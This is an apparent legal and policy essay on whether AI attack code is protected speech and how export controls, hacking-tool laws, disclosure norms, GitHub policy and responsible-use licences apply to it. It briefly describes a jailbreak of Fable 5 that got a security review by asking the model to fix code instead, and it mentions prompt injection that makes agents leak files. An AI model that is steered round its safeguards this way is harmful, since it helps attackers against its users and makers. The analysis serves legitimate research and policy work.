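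The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the law violated the First Amendment. They lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that a court may not assume that it does. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Code with no "expressive purpose, use, or intent" gets no protection.

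The Third Circuit rejected the comparison of code to a musical score because composing and playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can perform a task without communicating anything to anyone. The judges borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to do it, though that doesn't make the robbery speech.

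The judges then listed the facts that a court should consider:

- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what the code communicates, if anything.

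The Third Circuit did not explain how to weigh these factors, and it did not apply them to the gun files. In their complaint, the plaintiffs had listed file formats and asserted that every file expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", but they had not explained which files could program a printer, how people used the files or what ideas the files conveyed. The trial judge had invited them to add such facts, and they had declined. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether New Jersey's law violates the First Amendment.

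One remark in the opinion comes closer to addressing attack code than anything in the three older cases. The judges wrote that laws against distributing "destructive viruses or ransomware" are not unconstitutional just because they restrict what programmers can express. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The outcome did not depend on this remark, so later courts need not follow it. Even under the remark, someone could still challenge a particular law as too broad.

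The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blamed the loss largely on "legal technicalities and perceived factual deficiencies". That describes the outcome fairly, but the new duty to supply facts is more than a technicality, because publishers in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must now meet it before the government has to justify its law. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protection, because the court had confirmed that code can be speech.

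### The petition to the Supreme Court

In April 2026 the appeals court refused to rehear the case, and in August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), No. 26-184, raises two questions. One is whether the case should go back to Texas, where it began. A Texas trial judge had transferred it to New Jersey, the appeals court for Texas had ruled the transfer unlawful, and the New Jersey court had refused to return it. A Supreme Court ruling on that question alone would not change the law on code.

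The other question is whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more", or only code whose publisher can show further signs of expressiveness. Defense Distributed argues that the appeals courts now disagree. A court in Ohio considers the function of source code only when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it, while a court in New Jersey can find that the function keeps the code from counting as speech at all. Defense Distributed adds in its petition that publishers of unfamiliar technology may now need expert technical detail at the start of a case.

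The New Jersey ruling named the Sixth Circuit and rejected its reasoning, so the two courts do disagree. The petition's claim that other appeals courts agree with it is less convincing. It cites the DVD ruling as support, but that ruling also denied protection to some uses of code. It also cites a 2022 opinion from the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which described the courts as unanimous that code is speech, but nobody had disputed the point in that case. The practical difference between the two rules is also unclear, because a fuller complaint might have satisfied both.

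According to Defense Distributed, a federal trial court in Florida, outside the region, found the new test persuasive two weeks after the ruling and refused temporary relief because the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts. In that case, CTRLPEW and four other plaintiffs are suing California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney (*First Amended Complaint*, 2026).

New Jersey at first chose not to answer the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court asked for a response in September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. That was still the latest docket entry at the start of December, and the Court had not yet decided whether to hear the case.

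### Four things a researcher might publish

No court appears to have ruled on AI attack code, so applying these cases to it means predicting how judges would reason. If a legislature banned the distribution of anything designed to defeat an AI model's safeguards, or required researchers to get an official's permission before publishing it, the prediction would depend heavily on what the researcher released.

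A paper with pseudocode is the easiest case for First Amendment protection. Pseudocode describes the steps of a program for human readers, and an ordinary computer can't run it. The nearest precedent is Bernstein's set of English instructions, which the Ninth Circuit placed closer to the core of the First Amendment than his source code. The Ohio ruling protects source code, so a court that followed it would have little reason to treat a paper worse. The paper also resembles the blueprint or recipe in the DVD ruling, because it has no effect until someone understands it. It would probably pass the 2026 test too, since its author is explaining an idea to other people.

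AI has narrowed the practical difference between a paper and a program. Fang and colleagues tested AI agents that could turn some published attacks into running code from the paper's text alone. The judges in the DVD case noted that early programs could already translate English descriptions into source code, and they still thought the English was clearly protected. A paper should therefore remain protected even if readers can quickly turn it into a tool. The main exception is writing that counsels people to commit crimes, which several courts have placed outside the First Amendment, but an ordinary research paper would not fit that description.

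A repository containing source code, comments and a guide to running it would probably count as speech under all four approaches. Under the Bernstein approach, researchers would need to show that people in AI security use such code to state and check results, which they could do easily. A permission system with vague standards and no deadlines would then be hard to defend, although the opinion is no longer binding. In Ohio, researchers would not need that evidence. The government would have to prove that attack code does real harm and that a ban would reduce it. Researchers could answer that people can rebuild many attacks from papers or get copies from abroad.

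The DVD ruling is much less favourable to the repository. Attack code opens something that its owner has tried to lock, so the skeleton key comparison fits it well. A ban that applied only because of what the code does to a model could survive, even if researchers learn from reading the code. The researchers' best reply would be that the ban is too broad. The DMCA had exceptions for some encryption research, and a law with no exception for people who test models to fix them would be easier to challenge. Unlike Corley, who never proposed a narrower rule for DeCSS, researchers could also suggest one, such as allowing release only to people whose identity the publisher has checked.

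Under the 2026 test, comments, a linked paper and a record of other researchers using the code are evidence that helps show whom the author is addressing and why. But this evidence only helps establish that the First Amendment covers the repository. The Third Circuit did not say how strictly a court should then examine the ban.

A bare list of working prompts is harder to classify, because people can read most prompts but the publisher has chosen them for their effect on a machine. The remark about spoken commands in Bernstein's case favours the publisher, since people now operate AI models with ordinary sentences. The Ohio ruling was about source code and would apply only by analogy, though it would be odd to protect code because programmers can read it but refuse to protect English. The judges in the DVD case predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions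 written for people, and did not think this would stop the instructions from being speech.

The trading-program case weighs against protecting a list of prompts. Someone who copies a prompt from the list and pastes it into a chatbot need not understand it, just as the traders did not need to understand the signals they followed. The list would also be weak on almost every factor of the 2026 test, because it has no commentary and does not say whom it is for or what it shows. A string of apparently random characters that defeats a model would do worst. Readable prompts may be better protected than code, however, because a government would struggle to argue that a ban on English sentences has nothing to do with their content, and so might face a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny.

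A hosted attack service has the weakest claim to protection as speech. Bernstein's and Junger's arguments depended on programmers reading source code, but visitors to the service enter a request and get a result without seeing the code or how the attack works. Under the DVD ruling, the operator's instructions to the computer are not protected, and the service resembles the trading program if visitors simply use what it produces. It also comes closest to what the Third Circuit called purely functional code. The operator could still publish a page explaining the attack, which would be speech, and a government could close the service without restricting that page.

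### What a stated research purpose could add

A research-only notice has some legal value under the 2026 test because courts must now consider the code's purpose and intended audience, among other things. The notice is a record of both, written before any dispute began. The publisher of Tanager, the imaginary attack repository, could therefore cite its notice in court if a state tried to ban the code.

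A one-sentence notice would probably not be enough. The gun-file plaintiffs also claimed scientific value for everything they published, and the Third Circuit gave that claim no weight because they supplied no facts to support it. A notice would carry more weight if the repository included an explanation of the method, tests that other researchers could repeat, and examples of people using the code for research. Advertising how easily the code gets harmful answers would weaken the notice. The sellers of the trading program lost protection largely because of how they told customers to use it.

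Purpose matters less once a court accepts that the code is speech. In the DVD case, Corley's liability did not depend on the claim that Johansen had designed DeCSS for a Linux player, or on Corley's wish to show readers his evidence. A research notice could therefore help its author obtain First Amendment review and still leave the author bound by a ban that targets what the code does.

### Why the First Amendment does not stop private restrictions

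The First Amendment restricts Congress, and courts also apply it to the states, which is why the gun-file plaintiffs could use it against New Jersey. It does not restrict private parties. Without violating it, GitHub can delete a repository, an AI company can close a researcher's account, a journal can demand that an author withhold code, and a researcher can publish attack code under a licence that forbids certain uses.

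The First Amendment can apply even in lawsuits between private parties. The courts tested the film studios' case against it because the studios relied on a statute that restricted what Corley could publish. A researcher who sues over a breach of a copyright licence also relies on a statute. However, copyright law already protects speech by leaving ideas free for anyone to use and by allowing some unlicensed copying as fair use. The Second Circuit noted that, except in an extraordinary case, the First Amendment gives people no further right to use copyrighted material.

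The First Amendment would therefore probably offer little defence to someone who copied attack code, used it for fraud and was sued by the author over the licence. The author can also try to use a licence to impose a restriction that a legislature might be unable to impose by statute. Whether a court would enforce that restriction depends on copyright and contract law.

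## Exploit code: arms control, criminal law and a voluntary norm, 1988 to 2026

Exploits help people defend a product as well as attack it. A company's testers run exploits against its own network to see which ones get in, and antivirus makers study them so their products can recognise an attack. AI attack code has the same double use, which makes exploits a closer comparison than encryption programs or DeCSS. Governments have tried to restrict exploits through export control and criminal law, while researchers and software companies worked out a voluntary practice for handling them.

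### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software bought from Western companies. Campaigners pressed the British government to restrict the trade through export law. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty governments, to put "intrusion software" on its control list (Hinck, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, 2018). The Arrangement cannot bind its members, so each has to write the control into its own law.

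A program must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. Its developer must have written or adapted it specifically to hide from monitoring software or to get past a device's "protective countermeasures". It must also either extract data from a computer or network device, or change a program's normal running so that it carries out instructions from outside. An exploit that gets past a computer's defences and makes it run the intruder's commands clearly meets both conditions.

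However, the negotiators controlled only the systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, apparently so that malware researchers could keep exchanging samples. The obvious targets were toolkits like the one the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies.

They also controlled the technical information needed to develop intrusion software. This caused most of the trouble with researchers, who constantly send each other explanations of how to exploit flaws. On an ordinary reading, such an explanation is information for developing an exploit.

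### The American proposal and its withdrawal

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its version in May 2015 as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The bureau said exporters would need licences for commercial penetration-testing products, which security staff use to attack their own or a client's systems with permission. A researcher might also need a licence to send any exploit abroad or show it to a foreign national. The bureau withdrew exemptions that would have covered many commercial products and offered no exception for security research.

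The proposal received almost 300 comments. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, objected that the definition covered ordinary protective software, which also hooks into a system and modifies its code. Researchers worried about proof-of-concept exploits, which they write to show that a flaw is real. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters thought the control on technical information could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

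Under the proposal, a researcher might also have needed a licence to warn a foreign manufacturer privately about an exploit, but not to post the same exploit publicly, where criminals could read it. American export rules did not cover published material, but a confidential report would not have counted as published.

The bureau withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised to seek removal of the controls at that year's Wassenaar meetings, but the other members would not agree even to narrower wording. The American delegation, which now included technical experts from the security industry, secured narrower wording in December 2017.

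The members narrowed one of the software controls from programs that operate or communicate with intrusion software to programs for "command and control" of it. They also excluded software that only delivers authorised updates, and exempted technical information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and advised the delegation, told CyberScoop that researchers doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence. Hinck was more cautious because the definition of intrusion software was as broad as before, so a legitimate security tool unrelated to disclosing a flaw or responding to an incident could still fall under the controls.

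### What the United States controls now

The United States put the revised controls into force on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar first agreed on them. The interim version had drawn only 12 comments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) address the researchers' main worry by stating that the new controls do not cover exploits, even unpublished ones, although a military exploit may fall under the separate munitions rules. A researcher can privately send exploit code to a foreign vendor without a licence, and can explain how it works if the purpose is to get the flaw fixed. The bureau does control development information exchanged for other purposes, as well as platforms that deliver exploits or direct them once they are inside a target.

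Even for these items, an exporter often needs no licence, because the bureau created a general permission called License Exception ACE. *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out its current terms. The exception covers most destinations but not the most heavily embargoed countries. For a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia, it generally excludes government customers and allows private customers mainly for disclosure and incident response. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies face fewer restrictions.

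Exporters also cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission. This condition resembles the promise in a responsible-use licence, but it requires the exporter to consider the buyer's plans before the sale, and the government can punish an exporter who ignores them.

Some researchers still thought the exemption for disclosure was too narrow. They often share information about flaws without a particular repair in mind, but the exemption applies only when the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw. One company warned that it would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before talking to them. In its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), the bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this and kept the requirement. It also declined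 to widen the definitions, arguing that much of what researchers share was never subject to the controls.

### Whether the rules cover AI attack code

Published code is outside these export rules. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and lists posting on a public website as one way to qualify. A manuscript or program sent to conference organisers also qualifies if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. The rule has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make guns, but none for exploits or AI attack code.

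Tanager, the imaginary attack repository, therefore needs no export licence while it is on a public GitHub page under the MIT licence. The answer is less certain under a responsible-use licence, which may require anyone who passes on a copy to pass on the same limits. It is unclear from the wording whether that requirement is a restriction on "further dissemination". A group that sends its code only to people it has vetted has plainly not published it, so the exclusion for published code does not apply.

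Losing the exclusion matters only if the code is on the control list, and most AI attack code probably isn't. A jailbreak arguably meets the first part of the intrusion-software definition, since a model's safeguards are protective countermeasures in a loose sense. The second part, which requires taking data from the computer or making it run a foreign program, is harder to meet, because a jailbroken chatbot runs the same program as before and returns text that its maker wanted to block.

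If hidden text makes an AI agent send its user's private files to a stranger or run the stranger's commands, the result looks much like an ordinary break-in. Software that automatically generated and delivered such attacks might then count as one of the controlled platforms.

The bureau has discussed a similar case, phone jailbreaking, in which owners remove a manufacturer's limits on their own phones. It said that a commercial product specially designed to deliver jailbreaking exploits could need an export licence, but a publicly available one would not. If the bureau treated AI attack tools the same way, it could restrict a company that sells them but not a researcher who gives them away.

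### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to respond to an AI jailbreak by restricting the models themselves. It ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, neither of which had been under export controls before. Anthropic shut both off for everyone. The company said the government was concerned about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

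The legal basis was doubtful. The department's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries but applied to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model never receives its weights or source code, and that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. The department lifted the controls about a week later, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

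Moussouris, who had read the paper describing the bypass, criticised the order in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had given the models open-source code with security flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it, and the researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She argued that defenders need exactly this help and that removing it would make the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic's later classifier flags some harmless coding requests, which suggests that she was partly right on the second point.

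She compared the order with the 2013 Wassenaar entry, which had also accidentally covered defensive work. The comparison is fair on breadth, but the Wassenaar controls never covered published exploits and did little to restrain people who copied them. The 2026 order took effect at once because one company ran the models on its own servers and could switch them off.

### Criminal law and the publisher's intent

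Export control depends largely on what a program is and where it goes, while the main criminal laws on hacking tools depend much more on the maker's or supplier's state of mind.

The Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to criminalise certain dealings in hacking tools. Article 6 covers making, selling or distributing a program designed or adapted "primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer or disrupting it, if the person doing so intends it to be used for such an offence. The article expressly excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a system, and it lets countries opt out of most of its requirements.

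Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, added in 2007, has no such express exemption. It punishes anyone who prepares a computer offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. Security researchers protested that many of their tools could be used to break into computers, and some German developers took programs offline or moved them abroad.

In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear challenges to section 202c of the Criminal Code, but its explanation reassured most of the challengers. The court said the section covers a program only if its developer wrote or modified it with criminal use in mind. That intention must be outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or in advertising aimed at people who want it for illegal use. A program is not covered merely because it could be used to commit a crime. The accused must also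 have meant to prepare an offence.

Britain's section 3A, which Parliament added to the Computer Misuse Act in 2006, is riskier for publishers. It covers anyone who makes or supplies a tool intending it to be used for a computer offence, and also anyone who supplies one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. A researcher who posts a working exploit for a popular program can hardly be sure that nobody will misuse it. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the tool has widespread legitimate uses, and whether the supplier sent it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly.

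Prosecutions of researchers for openly publishing exploits appear to be very rare under either law. The better-known British convictions were of people who sold malware or attack services to criminals. Advertising to criminals and taking their money is good evidence of intent, but publishing a method with a test and a suggested repair is evidence against it. As with encryption, the law may still have discouraged some first publishers.

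A research-only notice is part of this evidence. In Germany it could help show that a program had no criminal purpose, if the program's design and promotion were consistent with the notice. It would help less against the British charge of believing that misuse was likely. A warning about criminals might even be evidence that the author expected some of them to download the code. In both countries, emails reporting the flaw to the vendor would probably be stronger evidence.

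These laws also fit AI jailbreaks poorly, because they concern tools for breaking into computers, intercepting data or disrupting systems. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot may commit other crimes but has not obviously broken into anything. A prosecutor might still argue that an account holder who deliberately defeats the safeguards exceeds the access the company allowed. Prosecuting someone over attack code that hijacks other people's AI agents would be much easier.

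### From full disclosure to deadlines

Researchers and vendors handle most published flaws through coordinated disclosure, without involving prosecutors or export officials. The practice took years of argument to settle.

The voluntary disclosure norm began in 1988, when the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University after a self-copying program had disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. The center takes reports of flaws, contacts every affected vendor and publishes an advisory once fixes are available. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that no vendor can suppress a report, because no single vendor owns it.

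In its early years, many researchers thought the center was too patient with vendors, who could leave a flaw unrepaired for months because customers did not know about it and the repair cost money. Supporters of "full disclosure" began posting complete details, often with an exploit, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They argued that criminals might already know about the flaw, that customers deserved the chance to protect themselves, and that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Vendors answered that publishing an exploit gave it to thousands of people who could never have written one. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called full disclosure "information anarchy".

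Both sides had valid complaints, and a fixed deadline addressed much of each. The best-known example is the policy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team gives a vendor 90 days to repair a flaw and publishes if the vendor misses the deadline. If the vendor repairs it in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw, because keeping it secret then mainly helps the attackers.

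The deadline gives a vendor a strong reason to finish the patch before a known date, when its customers, and criminals, will learn about the flaw. Without a deadline, every week of delay saves the vendor work and does it little harm. The threat to publish is credible because the researcher needs nobody's permission.

Researchers also benefit from waiting. The vendor's advisory credits them by name, which helps them find work and clients, and many vendors pay a bounty. They can still publish the whole finding, including the exploit, once a patch exists and publication does less damage. A researcher who publishes early may lose the bounty and the goodwill of colleagues. A vendor that threatens researchers risks getting no warning of the next flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a reminder of what can happen when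 vendors overreach or break promises.

This arrangement depends on the vendor having someone who reads the reports, admitting that the flaw exists and being able to fix it. If the vendor can't fix the flaw, users are as exposed when the embargo ends as they were when it began, and the researcher has gained only credit by waiting.

Bug bounties have put part of the voluntary disclosure norm at risk. Many companies now pay for reports only if the researcher signs a confidentiality agreement, and some agreements have no end date. The company can then leave the flaw unfixed, because the researcher has given up the threat to publish that made disclosure deadlines effective. Moussouris, who helped establish coordinated disclosure, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". AI companies' bounty programmes use the same kind of agreement.

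The American government took a larger part in coordination in July 2026, when the White House launched a federal clearinghouse. Moussouris says it coordinates the search for flaws, checks findings and prioritises repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

A flaw can remain dangerous after the vendor releases a patch, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was fixed. In early March 2021 Microsoft released patches for ProxyLogon, a group of flaws in its Exchange email server software. Chinese state-sponsored hackers were already using the flaws to break into servers around the world. About a week after the patches came out, a security researcher worked backwards from them and posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

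Microsoft's security team removed the Exchange exploit from GitHub after six hours, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). The team wanted to protect Exchange servers from attackers who would build on the code. Researchers were furious, partly because Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had taken down an exploit for its own product. The removal achieved little, since copies were still available elsewhere the next day and GitHub later let the researcher and others upload the code again.

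Until then, people could label almost any exploit "security research" and expect GitHub staff to leave it alone. In April 2021 GitHub proposed clearer rules, and its *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) invited comments until 1 June. The draft would have let staff restrict even legitimate research code if attackers were abusing it.

Most commenters objected. SecurityWeek reported that Jason Lang, a security consultant, told GitHub it was making itself the police of "what constitutes 'causing harm'". He pointed out that the wording might cover Metasploit, a collection of exploits that professional testers use every day and criminals also use.

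GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version that June, and it was friendlier to researchers. GitHub assumes that people who post exploits for research mean well. It forbids using the site in direct support of an unlawful attack that causes technical harm, for example as the server from which malware downloads its next component. When GitHub restricts a research project that attackers are abusing, it usually requires a login to view the project instead of removing it.

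Requiring a login is a modest barrier, since anyone can open an account, but it can interrupt malware that fetches the file automatically. GitHub is stricter with npm, its software package distribution service, which it regards as a place for installing and running code rather than for research.

GitHub proposed a similar approach to software that makes fake images or recordings of real people in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), arguing that removing code also removes information that defenders use. The exploit policy would usually allow AI attack code, partly because the code has research uses and partly because the policy defines technical harm as overloaded systems, physical damage, downtime or lost data. Someone who uses Tanager to make a chatbot write scam emails seriously harms the victims without causing any of these.

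## Responsible-use licences for AI and whether they can be enforced

If GitHub leaves Tanager, the imaginary attack repository, online while criminals use it for scam emails, its authors can forbid that use in the licence. The First Amendment restricts governments, so it largely leaves private authors free to set such terms. But a licence depends on the legal rights behind it, and usually only the holder of those rights can enforce it.

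### How the licences work

Developers who wanted to share AI work used to choose between an open-source licence, which puts no limits on use, and keeping the work to themselves. Many organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), first circulated in 2020, proposed turning such guidelines into licence terms. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea to 2018.

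The proposal included a sample licence. It grants everyone a free, worldwide copyright licence to copy, change and distribute the software. In return, users agree not to use it for any purpose on a list, such as spreading propaganda or imitating someone's voice to damage their reputation. Anyone who passes on any part of the software must include the whole licence, so the next user receives the same list. If a user breaks the rules, the author may end the licence, demand that the user return or destroy every copy, and publicise the violation for a year.

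A responsible-use licence has to be specific about which uses it prohibits. The licence for JSON, a widely used data format, once said that "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil," but Contractor and colleagues point out that most users can persuade themselves they are not doing evil.

People call these licences RAIL, for Responsible AI License. An OpenRAIL licence lets people use, change and share the material for any purpose except those it lists as prohibited, provided they keep the list attached to whatever they share. Other versions are stricter. The AI Pubs RAIL licence, written for academic authors, allows only research use, which makes "research only" a licence term and not just a notice.

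### Who uses them, and what they forbid

Two releases in 2022 made the licences popular. BigScience, a large research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under an OpenRAIL licence that forbids, among other things, using the model to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a similar licence. In 2023 Meta wrote its own licence for the open-weight model Llama 2, combining a list of forbidden uses with commercial limits. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a rival language model. Meta dropped the restriction on improving rival models in 2024.

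On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, RAIL licences covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022 and 24% in January 2024, or 41,700 repositories. Only the open-source Apache licence was more common, though RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 their share had fallen to 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, against 61.5% for open-source licences. That is still nearly 80,000 models, roughly double the January 2024 number if the two studies counted in the same way.

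Some developers have switched between restrictive and open-source licences. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's licence changed from restrictive to open-source and back. McDuff and colleagues link such changes to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

The 2024 study sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences forbade discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The 2025 study looked at 308 licences that people had made with a free online generator. The most common clauses in these licences banned deception, illegal acts and malware, but the generator inserts ten clauses automatically, so this ranking partly reflects its designers' choices. Nearly half of the 308 licences covered source code, but users chose fewer restrictions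 for code than for models.

None of the 22 types mentions defeating an AI model's safeguards. A standard list attached to Tanager would therefore allow the jailbreak and forbid only some uses of the results. The group could add a clause requiring permission from the model's owner, but academic researchers often test models without permission, so the clause would exclude them too.

### What copyright covers

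A copyright licence depends on a copyright, and there may not be one for model weights (the trained parameters). Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give two reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets the weights. Developers choose the data and the training method, but the US Copyright Office has said that giving general instructions to an AI system doesn't make someone the author of its output, and Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights may be nothing more than a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

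The fact that copyright protects object code is a weak argument that it also protects model weights. Both are long strings of numbers that few people can read, but object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, and nobody writes weights. A developer could instead rely on copyright in the software that runs the model, but that would achieve little because users can easily run most models with other software.

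Copyright covers source code more clearly than model weights because a programmer decides how to write the code. Anyone who copies a whole program without permission normally infringes the copyright, even if the program is free. A copyright claim over Tanager's code would therefore be stronger than a company's claim over a release of weights alone.

A copyright claim is weaker if an AI agent wrote the code. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would register a work with AI-generated parts, but that the copyright would cover only what a human contributed. A research group that gave an agent a short description of its attack and published the resulting code might own very little of it.

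Henderson and Lemley think a sufficiently creative prompt could be protected by copyright. A string of apparently random characters that a program found by trial and error probably could not be, because no human wrote it. The harmful answers that a jailbreak produces probably have no copyright protection either.

### A condition or a promise

Even if the copyright is valid, the owner's remedies for a breach depend on the wording and subject of the restriction. If a licence permits copying only on a certain condition, copying without meeting that condition infringes the copyright. Breaking a promise made in the licence is instead a breach of contract, which usually gives the owner weaker remedies.

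In the leading case, Robert Jacobsen had published free model-railway software under the Artistic License, an open-source licence, and a company run by Matthew Katzer used the code in a commercial product without following the licence terms, according to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*. Jacobsen asked for an order to stop the company. The trial judge treated the duty to credit the authors as only a promise. Mondaq's *Enforceability of Open Source Copyright Licenses* explains that the judge refused the order because a breach of contract does not create a presumption of irreparable harm.

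In August 2008 the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the terms were conditions. The licence had introduced them with the words "provided that", according to Stanford CIS (2008). The court also recognised that people who give software away have interests worth protecting, such as attracting collaborators and telling later users where the code came from. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Jacobsen was likely to win, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Rare Copyright Decision, Federal Circuit Affirms Enforceability of Open Source License* (2008).

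Contractor and colleagues' sample licence is unclear about whether its use restrictions are conditions or promises. It grants permission "subject to this License", which sounds like a condition, but the user also "agrees" to avoid the listed uses, which sounds like a promise. Better drafting could remove this ambiguity.

A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that breaking a use restriction may not infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's rights under copyright law, such as the right to copy or distribute the work. The case concerned a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. The game's terms banned such programs, but the court treated the ban as a contractual promise, so breaking it did not infringe copyright, because cheating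 at a game is not copying it.

Sending scam emails is not copying either, so a court that followed the ruling would probably treat Tanager's ban on fraud as a promise, however the group worded it. The group could argue that the fraudster had to copy the code to run it, but the World of Warcraft players had also copied the game to run it.

Unlike the restrictions on use, the duty to pass on the licence controls how people distribute the code, and it resembles the terms that Jacobsen enforced. Copyright law therefore gives the Tanager group a stronger case against someone who reposts the code without the licence than against someone who uses it for fraud.

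### Acceptance

If the ban is only a promise, the group has to show that the user agreed to it. American courts usually enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, but they are much less willing to enforce terms that merely appear on a website. Meta makes people click to accept its terms before they download Llama from the official source. A public GitHub repository normally just includes the licence as a file, and someone can download the code without opening the licence. The sample licence treats any use of the software as acceptance of its terms, but a court might not agree if the user had no reasonable notice of them.

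A contract also binds only the people who made it. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence terms changed or missing, though they give no measured rate. Someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original terms. Copyright is more useful because it applies to everyone. A person who copies Tanager from a site that removed the licence still needs the owner's permission, even if they don't know it. But if the copyright claim fails, as it may for weights, removing the licence leaves the developer with almost nothing to enforce against later users.

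Federal copyright law can also override a contract. Some courts refuse to enforce terms that let a company control copying that copyright law allows, while others usually enforce them. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected claims by X, the social media company, against a business that had collected public posts from its site. X did not own the posts, and the judge objected to X's attempt to create a private copyright system through its terms. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on harmful uses has a better chance of being enforced than a ban on competition, because preventing fraud or impersonation serves a purpose other than controlling copying.

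### Finding the user and going to court

An author won't see most violations of a use restriction. Software companies already use scanners to find open-source code in their products. A scanner may detect Tanager in a program, but it can't determine whether someone is using Tanager to test a model or to commit fraud. McDuff and colleagues call tools for checking whether people follow these licences "severely lacking". They suggest hidden marks that would help trace a model or its outputs, but these would do little to identify who ran a piece of attack code.

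If the target is a hosted model, the company that runs it may be able to recognise the attack in its records, but it is not a party to Tanager's licence. The researchers are parties to the licence, but they cannot see those records. If the target is an open-weight model on the fraudster's own computer, neither the company nor the researchers can see the attack.

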